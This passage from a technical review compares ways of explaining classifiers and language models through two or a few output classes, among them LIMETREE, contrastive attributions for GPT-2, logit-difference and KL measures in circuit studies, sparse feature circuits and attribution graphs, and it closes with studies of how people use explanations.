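The contrastive output of Wang and Wang performed about as well as the better of the two standard choices for FullGrad and the path methods. The paper is inconsistent about GradCAM. Its discussion of the results describes the contrastive output as worse for class activation methods such as GradCAM, but the summary that follows says the output is competitive for these methods. In theory, weighted contrast and the probability should make GradCAM rank the pixels identically, because the two gradients differ only by a positive factor. Any real difference must come from rounding, when that factor is close to zero, or from a different form of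 contrast.

This benchmark is the best of the image tests for checking correctness, but it tests contrast poorly. A watermark that overrides everything else favours its class over every rival. Weighted contrast is supposed to help when two classes share most of their evidence, and the benchmark contains no such case.

### One tree for several classes

The opposite approach is to explain several classes together. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMETREE*, argue that separate explanations for each class can contradict one another. LIME, their main baseline, fits a new linear model to the probability of each class it explains. Each model compares one class with all the rest, so a reader who sees a probability of 0.4 can't tell whether another class is more probable or the remaining 0.6 is spread thinly over many. Two such models may also rely on different features, so that a change based on one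 explanation ("remove this to get class B") makes the other invalid. The revised journal version, *LIMETREE* (2025), keeps the same argument and method.

Their alternative is a single decision tree that predicts the probabilities of all the chosen classes at once. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into d segments, each of which can be visible or blacked out.
2. Run the classifier on all 2^d combinations.
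3. Fit one regression tree whose branches ask whether a segment is visible, and whose leaves hold a probability for each class.
4. Keep adding branches until the error is small enough.

The error is the squared difference between the tree's and the classifier's probabilities, summed over the classes, halved if there is more than one class, and averaged with more weight on combinations close to the original picture. In one example, a classifier gives a photograph of a dog with a ball a 99.28% probability of "tennis ball". The tree shows that without the segment containing the ball, the prediction becomes "golden retriever" with 97% probability. Because all the classes share the same branches, the tree's explanations of how the ball affects "tennis ball" and "golden retriever" can't contradict each other.

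Sokol and Flach measured the error for the classifier's top three predictions on three sets of images and two of tabular data.

| Data | Classes | LIME, error × 100 | Tree at two thirds of full depth | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.72 | 0.48 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.91 | 2.17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.42 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Wine | 3 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Forest cover | 7 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

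The zero errors are unsurprising, because a complete tree has a leaf for every combination of segments (256 for eight segments) and is therefore a lookup table of the classifier's outputs. It is still useful for what-if questions, but it is too large to read as a whole. For tabular data, even the complete tree has some error, because each leaf covers a range of values. One variant, which replaces each leaf's average with the classifier's output for a single representative input, did far worse than LIME on both tabular sets, with errors of 58 and 35 on the same scale.

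The comparison with LIME sets one joint tree against several linear models, so it changes both the type of model and whether the classes are modelled together. Other figures from the same experiment suggest that the gain comes from using a tree. When Sokol and Flach explained only the top ImageNet class, the tree's error was 0.60 and LIME's was 3.67. The tree that modelled three classes together also had an error of 0.60 for that top class, and the two kinds of tree had equal errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 too, so joint modelling did not change accuracy for the top class.

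The tree's benefit would have to be consistency, which these experiments did not measure, although a pilot study with eight people favoured the tree. How often separate surrogates contradict each other depends on how one fits them. If LIME uses the same altered inputs, the same weights and all the features for every class, the coefficients for "tennis ball" minus those for "golden retriever" are exactly the coefficients it would give for the difference between the two probabilities, because least squares is linear in the values it fits. Each feature's coefficients also sum to zero over all the classes, as changes in the probabilities do. Contradictions can arise when LIME picks a few features separately for each class, when it draws new samples each time, or when the surrogates are separate trees with different branches.

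## Language models explained through two or a few output tokens

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each step is a classification in which every token in the model's vocabulary is a class. Most of the studies below use GPT-2, a 2019 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which form about 1.26 billion pairs. Nobody can read that many comparisons, so researchers pick two tokens, or the few most likely ones, and explain the model's choice among those.

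### Why "barking" and not "crying"

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that ordinary attributions are especially uninformative for language models. The next word has to fit the sentence in part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and a single set of scores mixes the evidence for all of these.

One example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the highest score to the last word, "from". That may explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". If we ask why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" counts in favour of "barking". If the alternative is "walking", the word "stop" does, since barking is more likely to be a nuisance that people want to stop.

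They adapt three attribution methods to such questions. Let q(t) and q(f) be the model's outputs, such as logits, for the target and the foil, and let x_i be the list of numbers that represents input word i.

- Gradient norm: take the gradient of q(t) − q(f) with respect to x_i, and add up the absolute values of its entries.
- Gradient × input: take the inner product of the same gradient with x_i.
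- Erasure: replace x_i with zeros, and record how much q(t) − q(f) falls.

When the outputs are logits, all three methods explain the log-odds of the target against the foil. Suppose erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 3 each. Ordinary erasure gives "from" a score of 3, and the contrastive version gives it 0. For erasure and gradient × input, the contrastive score is the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. The contrastive gradient norm isn't the difference between the two ordinary norms, and it has no sign, so it can't show which of the two words an input favours.

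### A test on grammar

Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on sentences in which the relevant evidence is known. They used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". They report writing rules to find this evidence in 12 types of sentence, or paradigms, but their results list only 11.

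One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the evidence always scores highest among the input words and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The table shows the published figures averaged over the 11 paradigms for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo, a similar model (2.7 billion).

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
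| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | 0.57 | – |

The contrastive versions do better in every comparison, but most of the gains are small. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient × input is no better than random scores.

The averages hide large differences between paradigms. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word "this" rules out "mice" and comes immediately before the noun. On such sentences, ordinary gradient × input scored 0.98 with GPT-2, and the contrastive version only 0.51. With an adjective in between, as in "this upset child", the ordinary version scored 0.35 and the contrastive version 0.45. Yin and Neubig found that the benefit of contrast usually grows with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. Ordinary attributions tend to be highest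 on the last word, whichever prediction is being explained, so they do well when that word is the evidence. This explains the ordinary version's 0.98 but not the contrastive version's 0.51, because a contrastive method should also find that "this" is the evidence against "mice".

This test measures agreement with English grammar, not faithfulness to the model, and scoring a heatmap against a box around the object has the same limitation. One of the rules is also doubtful. In "Even these trucks have often slowed", it counts "even" as the evidence against "ever", but "ever" is wrong because nothing negative comes before it. A small user study also narrowly favoured the contrastive versions.

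Choosing a foil remains a problem when there are 50,256 of them. Yin and Neubig looked for groups of foils that require similar evidence to rule out. They took the most frequent words in each part of speech as targets, explained each one against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, and clustered the foils by their explanations. For the target "he", one group consisted of female pronouns. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words for nationality or race. The published groups are selected examples, but they suggest that a few well-chosen foils could represent thousands. Contrastive attribution has since become easy to use, and Inseq, a general attribution library, has a tutorial on it called *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution*.

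### Why circuit studies use the logit difference

Attributions to input words describe a model's outputs. Circuit studies try to find the internal parts that carry out a task, and many also measure success by comparing two output tokens.

One reason is that the logit difference suits the way these models add things up. GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. For each token of the text, it keeps a running list of numbers, and each part of the network adds its output to that list. The main parts are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. If part c adds r_c to the list, and w_a and w_b are the output weights of two tokens, then, apart from a final rescaling,

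z_a − z_b = Σ_c (w_a − w_b) · r_c.

Each part therefore contributes directly to the logit difference, and the contributions add up. Probabilities can't be divided as simply. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Parts of the model also act indirectly, by changing what later parts do. Activation patching measures the direct and indirect effects together. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save a part's output, and insert it while the model processes a similar prompt with a different answer. If the logit difference moves towards the first prompt's answer, the part carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

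### The circuit that chooses between Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference between the correct and incorrect names averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

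They searched backwards from the output. First they looked for heads that directly affect the logit difference, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that this name has appeared before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
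3. The "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Evidence other than the logit difference also supports these roles. Wang and colleagues simulated what the three name movers would write if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the circuit relies on detecting repeated names, a second "Mary" should disrupt it. The result matched this prediction. When they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the sentence repeated "John".

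To score the circuit's faithfulness, they switched off all the heads outside it and measured the average logit difference again. The new average was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so by this measure the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

A high score of this kind doesn't guarantee that the circuit is complete. The model has two heads that work against the correct name, and several backup heads that take over if the name movers fail. A smaller circuit without these heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that leaving out parts that lower the logit difference can make up for missing parts that raise it.

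Wang and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing their logit differences. For the worst sets of heads they found, these differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original value. The 26-head circuit and the smaller one did about equally badly in this search.

### What the two names leave out

The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". In a sentence with these average values, "John" would have a probability of about 1.4%, and all other tokens would share the remaining probability, roughly 50%.

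We can write this prediction as a class tree with two steps. The log-odds of "one of the two names" against "anything else" are about 0.02, and the log-odds of "Mary" against "John" are 3.56. The circuit explains the second step, where the model is nearly certain, but not the first, where its probability is split almost evenly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on this task, far below 99.3%, probably because the paper counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores higher than every other token.

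The method of switching off heads also hides the first step. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. As they note, this removes information about which name to write but keeps whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. They also left all the MLPs running. The circuit therefore did not have to compute that the sentence needs a name.

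Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference because it excludes heads that raise the logits of all names equally, which they argue shouldn't count as part of this circuit. I think excluding these heads is right when explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but it leaves out part of why the model wrote "Mary".

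The omission can also make results misleading. Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 0.6, the foil 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and removing one part of the model changes these probabilities to 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93.

| Quantity | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the target against the foil | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| Probability of the target | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Log-odds of the target against everything else | 0.41 | −2.75 |
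| Total probability of the target and foil | 0.9 | 0.07 |

Removing the part makes both answers unlikely. Relative to all other tokens, the part had added 4.53 to the target's logit and 5.63 to the foil's, and it was the main reason that either answer was likely. Because the foil loses more than the target, the log-odds of the target over the foil rise by 1.10. Someone who measured only this difference would wrongly conclude that the part had been working against the target.

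The change shows up in the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, which is 3.14 bits. The chain rule splits this between the two steps of the tree. The step that separates the two answers from everything else contributes 2.99 bits, and the choice between target and foil contributes only 0.15.

A patch that damages the model can also appear to partly restore its original behavior. Suppose the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers is 3.56 on the original prompt and −3.56 on a prompt with the names swapped. Researchers often rescale patching results so that the swapped prompt scores 0 and the original scores 1. A patch that broke the model completely and made all tokens equally likely would give a logit difference of 0, and therefore a score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and advise checking each answer's logit or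 log-probability separately. Reporting the total probability of the two answers would also expose the problem, with little extra computation.

### Comparing measures of a circuit

An alternative is to measure the probability of the correct answer. This would reveal the collapse from 0.6 to 0.06, but it can miss harmful heads when the probability is already low. Zhang and Nanda repeated part of the search for the Mary-and-John circuit with different measures and looked for the two heads that work against the correct name. On prompts with the names swapped, the probability of the original answer is already about 0.03, so patching in a harmful head can't lower it by more than that. Their threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027, and one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, so they would have missed that head using probability. They detected both heads using logit difference and KL divergence.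 When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detectable by probability, though both still were by logit difference.

The measure also affects where a fact seems to be stored. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at each word of the subject. The effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

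Still, the choice of prompts can matter more than the measure. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of "John", they found just one of the three name movers, even with the logit difference. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every combination of methods.

KL divergence compares whole output distributions, so using it doesn't require a foil. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections from a network one at a time if the measure hardly changes without them. The paper compares the circuits found by ACDC and two other algorithms with published circuits that researchers had found by hand. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if an algorithm perfectly separates the published circuit's connections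 from the rest and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The task measure is the logit difference for the names and Python documentation tasks, and a difference in probabilities for completing a range of years.

| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task measure | Subnetwork probing, KL | Subnetwork probing, task measure | Head importance, KL | Head importance, task measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary or John | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
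| Range of years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.805 | 0.821 |

Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed of the measures they tried. Their results support this for ACDC, but the head importance method did slightly better with the task measure on all three tasks. The comparison also assumes the published circuits are correct, though Conmy and colleagues doubt they are entirely reliable.

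One problem with the logit difference is that a circuit can exceed the model's value. The full model's logit difference is about 3.55, but in one run of an early version of ACDC that maximised this measure, the circuit's varied between 1.5 and 5.0. KL divergence penalises departures from the model in either direction. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered the heads that work against the correct name only when its threshold for removing connections was very low. Heimersheim and Nanda add that KL divergence also picks up many changes unrelated to the question. They trust the logit difference most but recommend computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

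Papers from 2026 still differ on how to score circuits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the change in logit difference between two prompts as the canonical statistic for circuits of this kind. If an answer has several tokens, such as a long country name, it uses only the first. *MechRL* (2026) scores circuits by 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence when every connection is cut. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit.

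KL divergence is also prone to rounding errors. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M because the computer rounds some tiny probabilities to exactly zero. It therefore uses differences between logits or probabilities instead, though its experiments with KL divergence led to similar conclusions. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a circuit-finding library's KL scores with a more precise calculation from the same logits. For 341 of the 739 connections in the published Mary-and-John circuit, the library's score was negative, which is impossible for KL divergence, or off by more than 10%. Cutting one connection often changes the output so little that rounding errors can be as large as the KL divergence itself. Some published rankings based on such scores may need to be recomputed.

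Other measures use more than two tokens but less than the whole vocabulary. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses KL divergence over only the 100 highest logits, along with how often two models agree on the most likely token. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a set of candidate answers for each prompt and checks whether the circuit picks the same candidate as the model, even when the model is wrong. This improves on an average logit difference, in which errors on individual prompts can cancel out. But if the only candidates in the invented example were the target and foil, the damaged model would still agree with the original, because it still gives the target a higher logit than the foil.

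Some evidence suggests that the most likely tokens are easier to explain than the full distribution. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the subset of the model, at a given size, that best reproduces its output. A small subset, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the top of the distribution. A circuit that matches the top few tokens could therefore be much smaller than one that matches all 50,257 probabilities, so the two shouldn't be held to the same standard of size.

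### Sparse feature circuits

An attention head usually has several unrelated functions, which makes a circuit of heads hard to interpret. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from smaller units, the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the output of a model component as a sum of a few active features, plus an error term for whatever the features miss. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun".

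Their main test is again a choice between two tokens. For pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measure is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", which equals the logit difference. They estimate each feature's effect on this measure from gradients, and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold. They then score a circuit C by

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

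where m is the average measure, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced by average values.

By this score, about 100 features and error terms explained most of the preference between verb forms in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the preference with individual neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. These figures leave out the first third of each circuit, which responds to specific words that differ between the training and test sentences. Part of the explained preference comes from the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

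The circuits that Marks and colleagues examined by hand were smaller, with 86 units for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and scored only 0.21. Some of their features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry this information past a clause such as "that the teacher sees" to the verb. This is a plausible account of how the models choose between "has" and "have", but it covers about a fifth of the preference and does not explain why a verb comes next.

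Marks and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of biographies. They used Bias in Bios, the same 27-profession data set as Jacovi and colleagues, but kept only professors and nurses. They trained a new two-class output layer on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. Because this model has only two possible answers, explaining it differs from explaining a 27-class model's choice between two professions.

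A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession (55 of 67 for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma). The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so if the classifier ignores gender, its predictions should agree with gender close to 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
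|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Removed, then output layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

These results are impressive because the retrained classifiers match those trained on balanced data without having seen any. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the classifier evidently relied on the ones chosen for removal. This is better evidence about mechanism than a match between outputs. Whether the method would work for all 27 professions is unknown. The effect of gender in Jacovi and colleagues' classifier varied widely with the rival profession, so a person might have to judge the features separately for many pairs.

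Marks and colleagues used no foil in their largest experiment. They sorted text into thousands of groups of similar predictions and found a circuit for each, using the log-probability of the actual next token. This avoids choosing a foil for every group, but it brings back the problem Yin and Neubig criticized, that an explanation mixes different kinds of evidence. In a group of texts with rising numbers, for example, the circuit combined features for counting upwards with features that copy earlier patterns.

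### Attribution graphs and their output tokens

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic explain a model's output on one prompt at a time, without choosing a foil. They train a replacement for the model's MLPs made of readable features. For each prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly, then draw a graph of how the features affect each other and the output. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute a letter through a separate path, and there are also features for being inside an acronym.

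The graph has output nodes only for the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability. A pruning step then removes features with little influence on those nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

This is a few-output restriction, but the model's own probabilities determine which tokens to keep. If the kept tokens have exactly 95% of the probability, the restriction loses 0.07 bits by the formula in the section on exact splits. It also reduces the blind spot of the logit difference, since a feature that supports both "Mary" and "John" can have a visible connection to each. Because the connections are linear, subtracting a feature's direct effect on "John" from its direct effect on "Mary" still gives the contrast.

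The cut-off works less well when the model is uncertain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method. The software's page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a default limit of 10 output tokens alongside the 95% threshold. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, ten of them have only 1% of the probability. In the Mary-and-John sentences, where other tokens have about half of the probability, the limit could easily apply before the graph reaches 95%. Users can change both settings. The software now also accepts custom targets, which can be particular tokens or directions inside the model, so a user can ask directly about the difference between two logits.

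A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects. They find the results generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. The graphs also take as given which earlier tokens each attention head attends to, so they don't explain why it attends to them. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the decisive step is that some heads make the name movers attend less to "John". An attribution graph of the same sentence could show "Mary" moving to the output, but it would omit this step, which selects her name.

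## Studies with people who use the explanations

The experiments so far mostly compared explanations with a model or with each other. Studies with people can also measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict what the model will do, and whether it helps them notice the model's mistakes. An explanation that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis because she likes its clear two-step explanation.

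### Interviews about a news classifier

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners, picked at random from 41 respondents to a recruitment survey. The participants had 1 to 20 years of experience, but weight of evidence was new to most of them, and they rated their familiarity with it at 0.9 on average on a scale from 0 to 7. Each worked through a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then used the tool to answer questions about the random forest that sorts news articles into six sections, thinking aloud as they worked. The whole study took an average of 1.7 hours per participant.

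In the second part, participants could view either a one-shot or a stepwise explanation of an article. They were asked, for example, why the model had not predicted a particular group of sections. Seven of the ten answered accurately using the stepwise explanations. One described the stepwise explanations as a "story of how the prediction was made". Another said that without the steps they would have overlooked a group of features that separated two of the sections.

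This result shows that practitioners can use the method after some training, but not that stepwise explanations work better than a single explanation. The study had no control group, and only a stepwise explanation could answer its questions precisely. With ten participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The scoring also limits what the result shows. Two of the researchers wrote an answer key in advance, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the key, for instance by naming a feature with a large positive weight. The study therefore tested whether people could read the chart. If the separate naive Bayes estimator behind the chart had given a feature the wrong weight, a participant who repeated the mistake would still have been marked correct.

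Seven of the ten participants also struggled with prior probabilities. They spent an average of a third of their tutorial time on the topic, and most still ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. Even so, participants could answer later questions that depended on the priors, perhaps because the tool also displayed the class probabilities. Two people gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value.

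Some of the more experienced participants distrusted anything that looked automatic, including the grouping of the sections into steps. Their worry about the grouping was sensible, since a different grouping can change which features seem to matter. But they were just as wary of the feature groups, which the researchers had made by hand. Not all participants expected to use the tool in their own work, though some thought it would help them explain predictions to customers.

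### Which explanations people like

Wan and colleagues asked people which of two "experts" they trusted more. One expert explained its prediction with a heatmap from an ordinary network, and the other with a path through a neural-backed decision tree. The two models always made the same prediction. Of the 374 respondents who chose one of the two experts, 65.9% chose the tree. For images that both models had misclassified, the figure was 73.5%.

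The figure may be higher for wrong predictions because people valued seeing the path expose the mistake, or because the path made the wrong answer more convincing. The survey measures preference, so it can't show that the tree helped anyone.

Sokol and Flach's pilot study of LIMETREE, which explains several classes with one tree, also favoured the tree over LIME, but it had only eight participants. Neither the pilot nor their measurements of error can separate the effect of using a tree from the effect of covering several classes together.

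A more recent experiment tested contrastive explanations of software agents that choose actions using explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches its staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, while an explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's has only two.

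Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and that these answers increased trust, people's sense that they understood the system, and their confidence that it was correct. None of these results shows that people understood the system better, and more confidence is only an improvement if the system is right. Winikoff found no clear benefit from giving an explanation rather than none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Contrastive answers may therefore do well partly because they are short.

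*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied loan decisions and found that participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on the importance of each feature (p = 0.015). Counterfactual explanations contrast the actual outcome with a different one by describing what would have to change to produce it. Six participants nevertheless found them helpful and easy to read.

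This result may not apply to a comparison between two classes, because "contrastive" can mean several things. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) distinguishes comparisons with another person's outcome, with the user's own past, and with a hypothetical alternative. All three differ from a comparison between two classes, which divides a logit difference among the features of one input.

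### Predicting which word GPT-2 prefers

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They recruited ten graduate students in machine learning and showed them the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words. The students guessed which word GPT-2 assigned a higher probability, then said whether the explanation had helped.

The study used 20 word pairs, all chosen to be easy to confuse. Ten came from grammar tests, such as "herself" and "himself" or "is" and "are". The other ten were pairs that GPT-2 tends to mix up, such as "son" and "brother" or "wine" and "grape". Each student judged ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair and one type of explanation for all 40. This gave 4,000 judgments, or about 800 for each of the five conditions. GPT-2 preferred the correct word in exactly half of the sentences, so a student who always chose the correct word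 would score 50%.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

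Contrastive explanations raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over ordinary ones, and by 3 to 4 points over no explanation. The gain over ordinary explanations is small and uncertain. Yin and Neubig's statistical model, which accounts for differences between students and between word pairs, estimates it at 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance.

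In the same analysis, contrastive explanations led to a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a loss of 1.0 point when it was wrong. The averages in the table show the opposite pattern, with contrastive explanations 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones when GPT-2 was right and 3.8 points better when it was wrong. Adjusting for students and word pairs could reverse the pattern, because each condition had only about 20 sets of 40 sentences. But a larger study is needed to confirm a result that depends so much on the adjustment.

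People's opinions of the explanations changed much more than their accuracy. For erasure, switching to the contrastive version increased the share rated useful by 18 points but improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Still, with contrastive erasure, students were right more often when they rated the explanation useful (70.52% of the time) than when they didn't (53.74%).

The contrastive explanation may also reveal the answer. Yin and Neubig computed each explanation from the word that GPT-2 preferred, and swapping the two words would reverse the sign of every contrastive score. For example, the sentence might be "Can you stop the dog from", with the options "barking" and "crying". If the explanation marks "dog" as evidence for the preferred word, anyone who knows that dogs bark can guess "barking" without knowing anything about GPT-2. An ordinary explanation that mainly highlights "from" doesn't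 give readers this clue.

Yin and Neubig acknowledge that earlier work advised against showing some explanations during a test because they can give away the answer, but they argue that scores on input words don't easily do this. The results partly support them, since accuracy would probably be far above 65.62% if the answer were obvious. But even a slight hint could produce a gain of 1.5 points. A more convincing test would show people explanations for some sentences and then have them predict GPT-2's choices on new sentences without explanations.

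### Noticing the model's mistakes

Wan and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations to detect a model's errors. Each question showed three images from CIFAR-10, one of which the model had misclassified, and people had to find that one without seeing the final predictions. They succeeded in 87 of 600 responses when shown heatmaps and class probabilities, and in 237 of 600 when shown the path through the tree without its last step.

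Wan and colleagues describe the tree group's result as nearly a threefold improvement over the heatmap group's. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree group beat chance by only 6 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from the heatmap group, which did much worse than chance, probably because something in the display drew people towards correctly classified images.

The tree group also received more information about the prediction. If the image shows a truck and the path includes "Animal", the mistake is obvious, but a heatmap that highlights the truck looks the same whether the model predicted "truck" or "cat". A fairer comparison would have shown the predicted class next to the heatmap. With ten familiar classes and clear images, the class name alone might have exposed most mistakes.

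About 37% of the tree's errors happened at the last step, which the survey hid, so nobody could have detected them from the path. If the survey images had the same mix of errors, someone who caught every earlier mistake and guessed on the rest would have answered correctly about 450 times out of 600. People evidently missed many errors they could have detected from the path.

Another survey used images so blurred that people could classify only 27.2% of them correctly without help. Wan and colleagues then showed the predictions of both models, one with a heatmap and the other with its path through the tree. The two models disagreed on every image. Each was right on 30% of the images, and both were wrong on the remaining 40%.

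With this help, people classified 42.5% of the images correctly. They agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the ordinary network in 167. Wan and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the tree, but it looks more like overreliance. The tree was right for only about 180 responses, so at least about 130 of the 312 responses agreed with a wrong prediction. The improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the tree's explanations helped, because everyone saw both predictions.

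Le and colleagues ran better-controlled experiments on this problem. They asked people recruited online to judge whether a house's price was low, medium or high, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- The model's prediction, with the weight of evidence for it.
- The same evidence, but with the prediction hidden.
- The weight of evidence for all three price classes, with the prediction hidden.

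Participants divided 100 points among the three classes according to how likely they thought each was. The scoring rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones.

People who saw the evidence for all three classes made better decisions than those in either of the other groups. They followed the model's wrong predictions less often than people who saw a recommendation, but rejected its correct predictions slightly more often. These two groups differed both in whether they saw the recommendation and in whether they saw evidence for the other classes, and people are naturally less likely to follow a prediction they can't see.

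The comparison between the two groups without a recommendation is more informative, because only the range of evidence differs. Seeing evidence for every class improved decisions and made people less likely to reject correct predictions. This is good support for explaining the alternatives as well as the predicted class, at least with three classes. The comparison doesn't test a stepwise explanation, because each chart compares one price class with the other two.

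### How many classes the studies covered

The argument for splitting an explanation is strongest when a model has many classes, but most of these studies used few.

| Study | Classes in the model | Choices in the human task | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Decisions and reliance on the model |
| Alvarez-Melis and colleagues | 6 | Open questions about groups of classes | Reading the explanation |
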